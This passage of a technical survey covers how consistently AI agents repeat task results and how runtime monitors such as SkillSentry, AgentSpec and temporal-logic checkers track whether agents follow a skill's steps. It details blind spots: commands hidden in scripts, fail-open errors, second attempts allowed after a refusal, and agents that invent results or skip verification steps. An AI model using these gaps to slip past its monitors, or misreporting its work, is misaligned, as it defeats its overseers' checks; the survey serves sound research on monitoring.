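Researchers use the word "repeat" for several different tests:

- An exact repeat uses the same request, data and setup. Any differences come from the model or its environment.
- A paraphrase changes the wording of the request but not the task, so it also tests sensitivity to wording.
- A new instance uses the same skill on different data, such as another pair of economic series. It may be easier or harder than the original.
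- An injected fault makes a tool fail on purpose, for example by timing out, to test whether the agent recovers.

Some benchmarks mix these. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so the customer's wording varies even when the task and database are the same.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varies three of them separately: the number of exact repeats (k), the strength of the rewording (ε) and the rate of injected faults (λ). A program checks only the final state of each task, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking, so the agent can use any method to reach it. For agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pass rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the stronger level of rewording, a drop of 14 runs out of 160 on only 20 tasks. The stronger level also adds irrelevant details and corrections partway through, so it tests more than wording. Gupta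 made only two runs per condition, which is too few to say much about exact repeats.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the pass rate under paraphrases, faults or changed data formats by the normal pass rate, capped at 1. This ratio misses changes that cancel out. If rewording made agent A pass a different eight of its ten tasks, it would still score 1.

Paraphrases of one task also should not count as separate tasks. The 30 requests in each of Lu and colleagues' test sets consist of three task instances in ten wordings each, and all wordings of an instance share the same verifier. If an agent cannot handle one instance, it will probably fail all ten versions. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two wordings of one instance. The 30 requests then carry about as much information as

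30 / (1 + 9r)

independent tasks. That is 30 if r is 0, about 5 if r is 0.5, and 3 if r is 1. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error for one round would be 7 points with 30 independent tasks but 23 points with three. Running the whole set five times, as Lu and colleagues do, does not add any new instances.

Results from repeated runs apply only to the setup that produced them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, a tool or a skill changes.

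### Scoring adherence separately from success

A verifier that checks only the final state can pass a run that broke the procedure. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this about τ-bench, where an agent might process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database correct. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes the right booking but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller was genuine, but someone who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut. Pan and colleagues would count skipping the check as a failure whatever the outcome.

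*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for compiling skills, also counts the order of steps when scoring adherence, the share of applicable requirements that a run satisfies. If the agent takes two steps in the wrong order, every requirement attached to that ordering rule fails. Suppose the detrending skill has five requirements, and a run performs all five steps but filters the data before converting it to real terms. The run scores 3/5 if the ordering rule is attached to both of those steps, but 5/6 if the order is listed as a separate sixth requirement. The score therefore depends partly on how the requirements are written.

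Every requirement also has equal weight, so a missing label can lower the score as much as the wrong λ. Averages hide the same difference here as they do for agents A and B. A mean adherence of 80% on a five-step skill could mean that every run skips one step, or that four runs in five are perfect and the fifth fails every step.

Checking requirements written in prose often takes judgment, and Dantanarayana and colleagues left it to GPT-5. The model drafted a list of requirements for each skill, and domain experts corrected the drafts. GPT-5 then judged whether each requirement was met, using the trace and any program code that controlled the run. The experts' corrections make the requirements more likely to be the right ones, but they do not show that GPT-5's verdicts are correct. GPT-5 can also tell from the code whether a run used a compiled skill, although the presence of code does not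 automatically earn credit.

Random errors by the judge make an agent look less consistent. If an agent meets a requirement in every run but the judge wrongly fails it 5% of the time, the measured pass^5 for that requirement will be 77% and the outcome consistency 0.81. Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. A judge that always accepts an agent's statement that it checked the data will give a perfect score to an agent that often skips the check. Judging the same traces several times can expose random errors, but finding systematic ones requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels or a programmatic check.

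## What repeated-run studies have found

Studies that repeat the same tasks have found very different levels of consistency. In one, a mid-range coding model passed some runs and failed others on half of its test cases. In another, GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks. The studies used different models, tasks and harnesses, so this difference alone does not show that newer models are more consistent.

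### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline customer-service part of τ-bench. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

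They set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so that differences between runs would come from sources such as rounding and server load. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, including Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models ran at default settings. This probably put them at a disadvantage in a test of consistency, but they were still generally more reliable than the other models.

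Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and the newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. The study's overall reliability score also covers robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts success. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily.

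Agents were much more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order in which they took them. Part of this gap comes from how consistency was measured, since taking the same actions in a different order lowers only the order score.

Rewording the tasks affected some models much more than others. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The latest models were generally a little less affected by these than older ones. Injected tool faults, such as timeouts, did little harm to most models. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than casual wording.

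However, retries made the fault test milder than it sounds. In the researchers' pseudocode, 20% of tool calls hit a fault, but the test software retries each of these calls up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault reaches the agent in about 2% of calls.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more, but they did not test this explanation. The scoring may also contribute, because outcome consistency gives a high score to an agent that always fails. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best agent completed only 3.8% of 106 long workflows in business software. An agent with that average pass rate must score at least (2 × 0.038 − 1)², or about 0.85, on outcome consistency.

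Partial credit can show variation among such failures. When Shi and colleagues gave four models three attempts at each task, the best of the three earned about 8 percentage points more partial credit on average than a single attempt.

The Princeton study has several limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Setting the temperature to zero may make some agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperature they need for their best accuracy. The study ran each benchmark with only one harness, and neither was Claude Code or Codex.

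The harness can make a large difference. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard from the same team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the CORE-Bench benchmark in a harness based on Claude Code, although corrections to the grading explain part of the gain. The team has paused adding new models to that leaderboard. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, on the separate dashboard for the reliability study, gives the same conclusions as the paper, also based on 24 months of releases. These findings do not cover GPT-6.

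### How many tasks had mixed results

Three other studies report how many tasks an agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, gave agents 107 planning problems, such as routing deliveries and scheduling staff. The agent has to write a program that finds a plan. A hidden verifier then checks that the plan breaks no rules and is good enough compared with a reference solution. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code three times on every task:

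| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed at least once (pass@3) | Passed every time (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 (56.3%) | 7 (21.9%) |
| Medium | 41 | 18 (43.9%) | 6 (14.6%) |
| Hard | 34 | 11 (32.4%) | 1 (2.9%) |

The agent's average pass rate on hard tasks was 13.7%, or 14 successful runs in total. It solved 11 hard tasks, so it solved nine of them only once.

The true variation may be larger, because Li, Cai and colleagues chose one of the three runs for its similarity to their main results. The paper is also unclear about whether the agent had skills. Its appendix says these runs used none, but the main text says all agents had four general skills, and the averages in the main results match these three runs.

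In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested coding assistants on 16 Java scenarios. Each scenario appears twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with a rude one, making 32 test cases. Over five runs, GLM-5.1 passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale.

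Half of the cases were unstable, but this share is probably not typical. Podivilov and colleagues picked GLM-5.1 because they expected a mid-range model to expose variation. A language model also played the user, so the agent may have received different messages in different runs.

In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard. At its low reasoning setting, Astra passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Its pass^5, the share of tasks passed in all five runs, was therefore 84%. Pass^5 cannot exceed the average pass rate, which was 87.2%. If every task had an 87.2% chance of success in each run, pass^5 would be about 50%.

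The individual run scores show that both isolated failures happened in the same run. They may have had a common cause, such as a temporary server problem, but two unrelated failures would also occur in the same run one time in five.

Astra's results could be consistent even when its runs took different paths. On one spreadsheet task, all five runs passed, but they took between two and seven batches of actions. The shortest run filled a whole column with one formula, while the longest entered formulas row by row.

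An agent is more likely to produce a mixed result in five runs than in three, so the next table uses the counting formulas to compare all three studies at k = 3. The last column gives the share of mixed results expected if the agent had the same chance of passing every task.

| Agent and tasks | Average pass rate | pass@3 | pass^3 | Mixed results | Mixed results if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
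| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 107 planning problems | 27.1% | 43.9% | 13.1% | 30.8% | 59.3% |
| GLM-5.1, 32 coding cases | 72.5% | 91.6% | 53.1% | 38.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 desktop tasks | 87.2% | 88.0% | 85.6% | 2.4% | 33.5% |

Astra rarely had mixed results on a task because nearly all of its failures fell on the same six tasks. Its high pass rate alone does not explain this consistency, since the same average would allow mixed results on a third of tasks.

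### What could explain the difference

Newer models are one possible explanation. The Princeton study is the best test of this because it compares older and newer models on the same tasks and in the same harnesses. It found that newer models brought limited gains in consistency up to May 2026. GPT-6 Astra may be an exception. Researchers could test this by running an older model five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks.

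Easier tasks probably explain part of the difference. The planning study varied the difficulty while keeping the model and harness the same. Of the tasks it could solve, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed seven of the 18 easy ones every time, but only one of the 11 hard ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that an agent can be more consistent on easy tasks than on hard ones.

The OSWorld tasks also seem to be nearly saturated. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for the highest score, 91.6% including partial credit. Perhaps the same few tasks are too hard for all three models, or contain errors. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the 50 tasks to reproduce models' scores and rankings on a larger set of 295. The share of unstable tasks may still differ between the two sets.

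The OSWorld tasks are also short, so small risks have fewer chances to add up. Astra needed about six batches of actions per task, compared with 43 on OSWorld 2.0, a harder benchmark of longer tasks. At the same low reasoning setting, Astra scored 90.8% on OSWorld and 68.2% on OSWorld 2.0. Aggarwal and colleagues report repeated runs only for the easier benchmark, so it is unclear whether Astra fails the same long tasks every time.

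A third explanation is that some environments are more structured. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is one reason reliability improved more on τ-bench, where agents use a fixed set of tools, than on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. They acknowledge that other differences may contribute. For example, GAIA agents browse the live web, and the two benchmarks use different harnesses.

Aggarwal and colleagues repeated their five runs with the same model and tasks, but in an environment that returned screenshots almost immediately after each action. Some screenshots arrived before the program had updated its window. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" dialog but received an image without it. The number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five, and pass^5 fell from 84% to 80%. A change this small could be chance, but similar experiments with more tasks could show how much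 instability comes from the environment.

The data can therefore partly separate the effect of difficulty from that of the model, but not the effect of structure from that of other differences between benchmarks.

### Repeated runs with skills

These studies do not test whether a skill makes an agent more consistent. Li, Cai and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 in Codex with and without their four general skills, but they ran each version only once. The agent passed 15 of the 32 easy tasks with the skills and 20 without them. On the 34 hard tasks, it passed seven with the skills and six without them.

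Across repeated runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate on easy tasks had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If GPT-5.4 varies by a similar amount, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 9 points (6.5 × √2). The 15.6-point drop on easy tasks is 1.7 times that, so it could be due to chance. The gain of one hard task is no evidence of a benefit.

### Whether stronger models remove the problem

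Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study, against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent. But current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, accuracy alone does not show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time.

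GPT-6 Astra's results fit this reply, since the agent was very consistent but its accuracy was well below 100%. They also suggest that inconsistency can nearly disappear on short tasks that a strong model handles well. The planning and coding studies found much more inconsistency, but they used weaker models. None of these studies repeatedly ran a model as strong as Astra on long, difficult tasks, where the answer matters most.

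The same figures suggest how much a monitor could raise an agent's pass rate by helping it repeat its own successes. If GLM-5.1 had passed, on every run, each coding case that it passed at least once, its pass rate would have risen from 72.5% to 96.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would have risen from 27.1% to 43.9%. GPT-6 Astra's would have risen by less than one percentage point, because 30 of its 32 failed runs were on tasks that it never passed.

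## How a monitor tracks a skill step by step

SkillSentry, which Lu and colleagues presented in August 2026, is a monitor built for skills. It turns a skill into a list of steps that software can track, then checks each of the agent's planned actions against that list. It can give the agent advice, block an action or stop the agent from finishing too early. The model still chooses every action, whereas in HEXIS a program determines which step comes next.

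### Turning a skill document into steps

A parser built on GPT-5.4 reads the skill document and writes a specification that lists the steps, the steps each one depends on, any tool or parameter value the skill prescribes, and the steps the agent must complete before it may finish. These required steps provide a completion condition, which the SKILL.md format lacks. Lu and colleagues tell the parser to preserve the document's meaning and not to add requirements.

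A program then checks the structure of the specification. Every step must have a unique identifier, every dependency must refer to an existing step, and every required final step must appear in the list of steps. Constraints on tools and parameters must be of a known type. The dependencies must not form a cycle. If converting to real terms depended on taking logarithms, and taking logarithms depended on converting to real terms, neither step could begin. When a check fails, SkillSentry returns the errors to the parser, which revises the specification.

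These checks catch mistakes that would make the monitor unusable, but they cannot show whether the specification matches the skill. A specification that left out frequency harmonization would pass, and the monitor would then never detect an agent skipping it. A specification that turned a loose ordering into a strict one would also pass, and the monitor would then reject some valid runs.

The source document can cause the same problem. SkillsBench's *Time Series Detrending for Macroeconomic Analysis*, a published version of the skill in the running example, goes straight from loading and cleaning the data to converting them to real terms, with no separate step for harmonizing frequencies. A parser that followed its instructions would not create one. Lu and colleagues appear to have used a different version, since they describe harmonization as an explicit requirement. Their method assumes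 that the skill document is correct and that the agent has picked the right skill.

Some procedures also do not fit the format. It has no field for conditional steps. If both economic series are already quarterly, the agent has nothing to harmonize, but a monitor that treats harmonization as a prerequisite will still block the next step until it detects a harmonizing command. The ban on cycles also rules out loops such as "revise until the check passes".

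### The guidance language

SkillSentry stores the specification in a small formal language, together with advice and patterns that another model-based component extracts from traces of earlier runs. Each step has its own entry. An invented entry for the filtering step could look like this:

```
step_id: apply_hp_filter
description: Split each logged series into trend and cycle
depends_on: take_logs
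constraints:
    parameter: lamb
    requirement: 1600 for quarterly data, 100 for annual data
logical_actions:
    action_id: run_filter
    patterns:
        tool: Bash
        command_match: hpfilter\(.*lamb
on_enter:
    suggestions: Check the data frequency before choosing lamb.
    warnings: Earlier runs used the annual value on quarterly data.
failure_patterns:
    tool: Bash
    command_match: lamb\s*=\s*100\b
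    reason: 100 is the usual value for annual data.
```

Here `hpfilter` is a Python function that applies the HP filter, `lamb` is its name for λ, and Bash is the tool that runs shell commands. The fields work as follows:

- `step_id` and `description` identify the step.
- `depends_on` names the steps that have to come first. The filtering step has one prerequisite, but a step can have several or none.
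- `constraints` records a tool the step requires, or a value or condition for one of its parameters.
- `logical_actions` lists what the agent has to do to complete the step. Each logical action has one or more patterns, and matching any one of them is enough. A pattern names a tool and can add a regular expression, a formula for matching text. The one above matches any command in which "hpfilter(" comes before "lamb" on the same line.
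- `on_enter` holds suggestions and warnings for the agent when it reaches the step.
- `failure_patterns` describes actions that earlier failed runs contained, each with a reason for caution. The pattern above matches a λ of 100 but not one of 1600.

A separate `termination` field, which applies to the whole skill, lists the required final steps.

None of the checks that Lu and colleagues describe for a live run uses the `constraints` field, even though it states the required λ. The requirement is written as ordinary text, such as "1600 for quarterly data", which a pattern matcher cannot evaluate. SkillSentry can therefore respond to a wrong λ only indirectly, through a hint, a failure pattern or a logical action whose pattern includes the value.

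### How the monitor records progress

SkillSentry builds a finite-state machine from the steps and their dependencies. Each step is a state that becomes active once the agent has completed all the steps it depends on. Two steps with no dependency between them can be active at the same time, so a skill's steps need not form a single sequence.

For a step s, let LA(s) be the set of its logical actions and M(s) the set of those that the monitor has matched so far. M(s) starts empty, and the step counts as complete when

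M(s) = LA(s).

This rule separates alternatives from requirements. If the agent can apply the filter with either of two tools, the step needs one logical action with two patterns, but if the agent has to filter two series, the step needs a logical action for each. The invented entry has only one logical action, so filtering consumption would complete the step even if the agent never filtered investment.

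The rule also requires each step to have enough logical actions to track. The language allows a step to have none, and on a literal reading of the formula, such a step is complete from the start. The component that studies earlier runs therefore looks for steps with too few actions.

SkillSentry matches the agent's planned action before the harness executes it. It must do this to block an action in time, but it may then count a step as done even though the command crashed. *Formal Skill* (2026) describes a system that stores more evidence, including the status of the last tool call, which files the agent has produced and whether verification passed. SkillSentry could also wait for the hook that runs after a tool call. According to Anthropic, this hook runs in Claude Code only if the call succeeded. In Codex, it also runs after shell commands that fail, so the monitor would have to inspect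 the output.

Even a command that runs without errors may do the wrong thing. These two calls both match the pattern in the invented entry:

```
hpfilter(log_consumption, lamb=1600)
hpfilter(log_consumption, lamb=100)
```

Only the first follows the skill on quarterly data, but either would count as completing the step. The pattern also cannot show whether the variable `log_consumption` really contains logarithms of inflation-adjusted data.

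A stricter pattern could accept only `lamb=1600`. A call with `lamb=100` would then leave the step incomplete, and the monitor would flag the incomplete step when the agent tried to finish. But the pattern would also miss a correct program that stores 1600 in a variable and passes it to the filter, and it would be wrong for annual data, for which SkillsBench recommends 100.

*MENTOR* (2026), a newer monitor for agents that use tools, checks argument values as well as the order of calls. It translates the permitted values into logical constraints that a program can test, and can suggest a corrected value when an agent uses a forbidden one. This is easiest when the value is a separate argument of a tool call, because a value such as λ is harder to find inside a long Python script.

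SkillSentry has no rule for marking a completed step as incomplete again. An agent could harmonize the series, run into an error, reload the original files and continue with the unharmonized data. The monitor would still treat harmonization as done.

### How the monitor responds to an action

The table shows how SkillSentry responds during a run.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent enters an active step for the first time | Add the step's suggestions and warnings to the context |
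| The action matches an active step | Allow it and record the match |
| The action matches a step with missing prerequisites | Refuse it and send a hint |
| The action matches a failure pattern for the first time | Refuse it and give the reason |
| The agent tries that action again | Allow it |
| The action matches nothing | Allow it without recording progress |
| The agent tries to finish with a required step missing | Refuse and send a hint |
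| The monitor has an internal error | Allow the action or the finish, and log the error |

Lu and colleagues give an example in which SkillSentry blocked an out-of-order action while Claude Haiku 4.5 was running the detrending skill in Claude Code. The agent loaded and inspected the data, then tried to convert them to real terms. SkillSentry recognized the conversion, found that frequency harmonization was incomplete, and blocked the action with a hint that named the missing step. The agent then called `write_frequency`, which combined the quarterly observations into an annual value. SkillSentry let the run continue and confirmed at the end that the agent had completed all the required steps.

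The intervention depended on the monitor identifying the first command as a conversion and `write_frequency` as a way of harmonizing the data. SkillSentry would have allowed the conversion if no pattern had matched it, and would have kept treating harmonization as missing if no pattern had matched `write_frequency`.

#### Hints on entering a step

Hints help with mistakes that checking the order of steps cannot catch. An agent may choose the right λ if it reads a warning about annual and quarterly values just before filtering, but it might overlook the same warning in a long skill document. The agent can still ignore a hint, since it is only more text in the context.

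The timing of the hint also matters. According to Anthropic, the model in Claude Code reads text from a hook in its next request. If SkillSentry treats the first filtering command as the start of the filtering step, the hint arrives after the model has chosen λ. If it sends the hint as soon as the previous step ends, the model can read it before choosing. Lu and colleagues do not say which event counts as entering a step.

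Anthropic recommends writing such text as facts, for example "The deployment target is production". Text that resembles a command from the system can trigger Claude's defenses against prompt injection, an attempt to control a model through instructions hidden in its input. Claude may then show the text to the user instead of acting on it.

#### Refusing a step that comes too early

The monitor's strongest intervention is refusing an action, as in the detrending case. Lu and colleagues call this refusal temporary, but they describe a second-attempt exception only for failure patterns, so an action that comes too early seems to stay blocked until the monitor detects the missing prerequisite.

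The monitor can wrongly block a step if the agent has already done the prerequisite in a way the monitor does not detect. Suppose the pattern for taking logarithms looks for `np.log`, but the agent uses Python's `math.log`. The monitor lets the command through without recording progress, then blocks the agent from applying the filter. A careful agent might notice that its data are already in logarithms and look for another way to satisfy the monitor. Another agent might simply take logarithms a second time, which would make the answer wrong. Repeating a harmonization would usually do less damage, because converting annual data to annual values again leaves them unchanged.

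A monitor can also miss a step because the hook never runs. In Codex, the hook before a tool call intercepts only simple shell commands so far, according to OpenAI.

Another difficulty is that agents often do several steps in one command. For example, one Python script might harmonize the data, convert them, take logarithms and apply the filter. Only the first step is active when the agent submits this script, so the script matches both an active step and later steps whose prerequisites are missing. Lu and colleagues do not say whether the rule for active steps or the rule for missing prerequisites takes priority.

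If the monitor refused the script, it might reject correct work, but if it allowed the script, it would let through any mistake in the order of the script's steps.

#### One refusal for actions linked to past failures

SkillSentry treats a failure pattern as a reason for doubt, not as proof of a mistake. It blocks the first matching action and explains why, then allows the action if the agent tries it again. In the detrending case, the agent had produced annual values, for which λ = 100 is the recommended setting. With the failure pattern in the invented entry, SkillSentry would block that correct choice once, but the agent could then repeat it, which a permanent block would prevent.

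The same leniency lets real mistakes through. If an agent repeats a command that sets λ = 100 on quarterly data, the monitor allows it and, because the command also matches `run_filter`, marks the step as complete. SkillSentry keeps one record per pattern, so after an early refusal, a different command matching the same pattern may run later without a warning.

#### Free passage for everything else

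SkillSentry allows any action that matches no pattern, because agents need to list files, look at data and try things out, and they may find valid methods that no earlier run contained. Security engineers usually choose the opposite default. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide to access control, recommends denying access by default because explicit rules are unlikely to cover every request. SkillSentry's patterns are incomplete too, but denying every unfamiliar action would block ordinary work.

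The monitor can enforce the order of only the actions it recognizes. If an agent saves its whole calculation in a file and runs `python analysis.py`, the command contains neither "hpfilter" nor "lamb", so a pattern that matches those words will miss the filtering step, whether or not the script is correct.

### The check before the agent may stop

When the agent signals that it has finished, SkillSentry compares the completed steps with the `termination` list. If a listed step is missing, it blocks the agent from finishing and prompts it to plan again. This catches an agent that stops after filtering without calculating the correlation. It can also catch a skipped step that the monitor missed earlier because of an unrecognized command.

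The list of required steps also helps detect invented results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simpler monitor that could not detect an invented result when the agent had made no tool call, because there was no output to check. SkillSentry would detect that no command had matched the correlation step. But it does not compare the final answer with the tool's output, so it would miss an agent that calculated one number and reported another.

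A valid method that the pattern doesn't cover can trigger a false alarm here too. If the pattern matches only `np.corrcoef` and the agent used another correlation function, the monitor will prompt the agent to do a step it has already done. Repeating the calculation takes time but should give the same number.

If the agent insists that it has finished, what happens next depends on the harness. Claude Code ends the turn after stop hooks have made the agent continue eight times in a row, but the count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, and users can raise the limit. In Codex, the monitor's refusal to let the agent stop becomes a new prompt that includes the monitor's reason.

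### When the monitor itself fails

If either of SkillSentry's checkers raises an error, the system allows the action or lets the agent finish, and logs the error for later diagnosis. A bug in the monitor therefore does not stop a run that might otherwise have succeeded.

MITRE's widely used catalog of software weaknesses lists this behavior, known as failing open, as a security weakness, partly because it can give administrators a false sense of security. Failing open is easier to defend in a tool that improves reliability, since an agent without its monitor is just an ordinary agent. Still, someone who does not read the error log may believe that the monitor checked a run when it did not. An error at the wrong moment could also leave a completed step unrecorded, so that the monitor rejects the next one.

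Failing open helps only when the software detects an error. A missing dependency or an overly narrow pattern raises no exception, so the checker works as programmed and may allow a faulty run or keep refusing a correct one.

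## Other ways to detect a deviation during a run

SkillSentry follows a run by matching the agent's actions to the steps of a skill. Other monitors test single actions against rules, check the order of actions, estimate where a run is heading, or look for runs that seem unusual.

| Method | What it observes | What it computes | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rules | One event, plus any history the rule's author decides to check | Whether a written condition is true | Before an action, after its result, or when the agent finishes |
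| Temporal assertions | The order of tool calls, sometimes with their arguments | Whether the sequence so far breaks a rule | When a call would break the rule, or at the end if a step is missing |
| Probabilistic models | A simplified state of the run | The chance of reaching a bad state | Before anything has gone wrong |
| Anomaly detectors | All the steps so far | Whether the run looks faulty or unusual | Once the fault shows in the trace |

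### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules about what an agent may do. One of their rules makes an agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. An invented rule for the detrending skill could look like this:

```
rule @check_lambda
trigger PythonREPL
check data_is_quarterly
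      lambda_is_not_1600
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The trigger is an attempt to run Python code. If both conditions are true, the response makes the model reconsider before the code runs. Other responses stop the run, ask the user or carry out a preset action. AgentSpec works with LangChain, a framework for building agents, and can step in before an action, after its result or when the agent finishes.

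Each condition is a small Python function, so it can compare numbers or look back through the run. It could therefore test the value of λ, which SkillSentry's live checks do not evaluate, but someone would have to write a function that finds λ in whatever code the agent produces.

To test the rules, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 they missed, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged about 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

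In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results give little evidence of how well the rules would handle hazards that nobody foresaw. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules instead, 96% of the alarms were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

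### Safe runs that still fail the skill

The household agent failed more than 40% of the safe tasks even without a monitor. Those tasks involved no hazard, so a safety rule could not have prevented the failures. Skipping frequency harmonization involves no hazard either, so a safety rule could not prevent an agent from doing it.

Safety rules mostly forbid actions, whereas a skill mostly requires them. A forbidden action is an event that can trigger a rule, but a skipped step produces no event, so the rule needs another trigger, such as a later step that depends on the missing one, or the end of the run. An agent can also satisfy every prohibition by doing nothing, so a low violation rate does not show that it follows the skill.

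### Assertions over the order of tool calls

Engineers who design computer chips have long used temporal assertions, which are rules about the order of events. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies them to agents through a Python package called Oroboro. The test system came from a Google tutorial, in which a main weather agent hands greetings and farewells to two other agents. One of its three assertions was:

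```
xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather
```

If control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call must be a greeting, and the one after that must return control to the weather agent. `>>` means "if this happens, then next", and `+` joins consecutive events.

No assertion failed in ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles, but assertions failed in three of ten runs with a small Llama 3.2 model in the greeting and farewell roles. In one of those three, the greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself. The assertion failed at that call, but the user's next question still got the right weather report, so checking only that last answer would have missed the error. The test is too small to estimate the rate of false alarms, and developers must define the events and write the assertions by hand.

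Requiring one call to follow directly after another is often too strict for a skill, because an agent may inspect a file between two steps. A looser rule only requires that something happened earlier. For the detrending skill, it could be

□(filter(x) ⇒ ◇⁻ harmonized(x)),

where □ means "always", ◇⁻ means "at some earlier point", and x is a particular dataset. An agent that harmonizes the data, reloads the original files and filters those would break this rule, while SkillSentry would still treat harmonization as done.

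*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of this form. It describes a SkillsBench run in which an agent had to mark moving objects in dashcam video. The specification required the agent to validate its estimate of the camera's own motion before using it, but the agent skipped the validation. Every tool call looked normal, and the final file passed its format check. A rule that tracks the estimate from the call that produced it to the call that used it detects the missing validation.

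On 152 labeled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Some of these runs come from a benchmark of attacks on skills, so the figures cover more than ordinary skipped steps. VIGIL also cannot monitor calculations inside a script if they never appear as tool calls.

Temporal rules can express the conditional steps and loops that SkillSentry's format lacks. For example, □(failed check ⇒ ◇ revision) requires a revision at some point after every failed check. However, a monitor cannot report this rule as broken during the run, because the revision may still come. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore leaves such rules until the run is over. *Agentproof* (2026) cites earlier monitoring research that separates rules satisfied so far from rules satisfied for good. The rule "calculate a correlation" is satisfied for good once the agent has done it, while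 a ban such as "never overwrite the original data" is only satisfied so far, because the agent could still break it before the run ends.

Elkoussy and Perez also tested a monitor that acts on its rules. Seven models followed procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls, using simple arithmetic tools with uninformative names. The monitor blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. This improved adherence for five of the seven models, most of all for the weakest, while two strong models did slightly worse. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. A stricter version that ended the run after three violations of the same rule gave the worst results for four models, because the models had no chance to recover.

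Those rules came from a correct trace of each task, which isn't available for a new task. An agent can also do every step in the right order and still get the content wrong. In a small scripted test, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) combined a monitor for the order of approvals with one that checked the text of a report. The order monitor missed an error in the text, and the text monitor missed absent and outdated approvals.

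### Estimating the chance of a bad outcome

A rule takes effect when the agent is about to break it, which can be too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Its method uses past runs to estimate how likely the current situation is to end badly, so the monitor can step in sooner. The paper tests the method only on safety, but the detrending skill can illustrate the calculation.

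ProbGuard begins by reducing the run to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. Here two are enough: whether all series have the same frequency, and whether the agent has filtered series with different frequencies. Together they give three states:

- **Mixed**: the frequencies differ, and the agent has not filtered the data.
- **Harmonized**: the frequencies match, and the agent has not filtered mixed data.
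- **Faulty**: the agent has filtered mixed data.

For simplicity, suppose that a run never leaves Harmonized or Faulty.

The next task is to estimate how often runs move between states. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state. The estimate is

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ counts the moves from state i to state j in past traces, nᵢ counts all moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of moves possible from i. Staying in the same state counts as a move. Adding 1 prevents a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it is missing from the traces.

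Suppose the traces contain 20 moves from Mixed, of which 12 stay there, 6 go to Harmonized and 2 go to Faulty. Adding one to the count for each of the three possible moves gives estimated probabilities of 13/23, 7/23 and 3/23.

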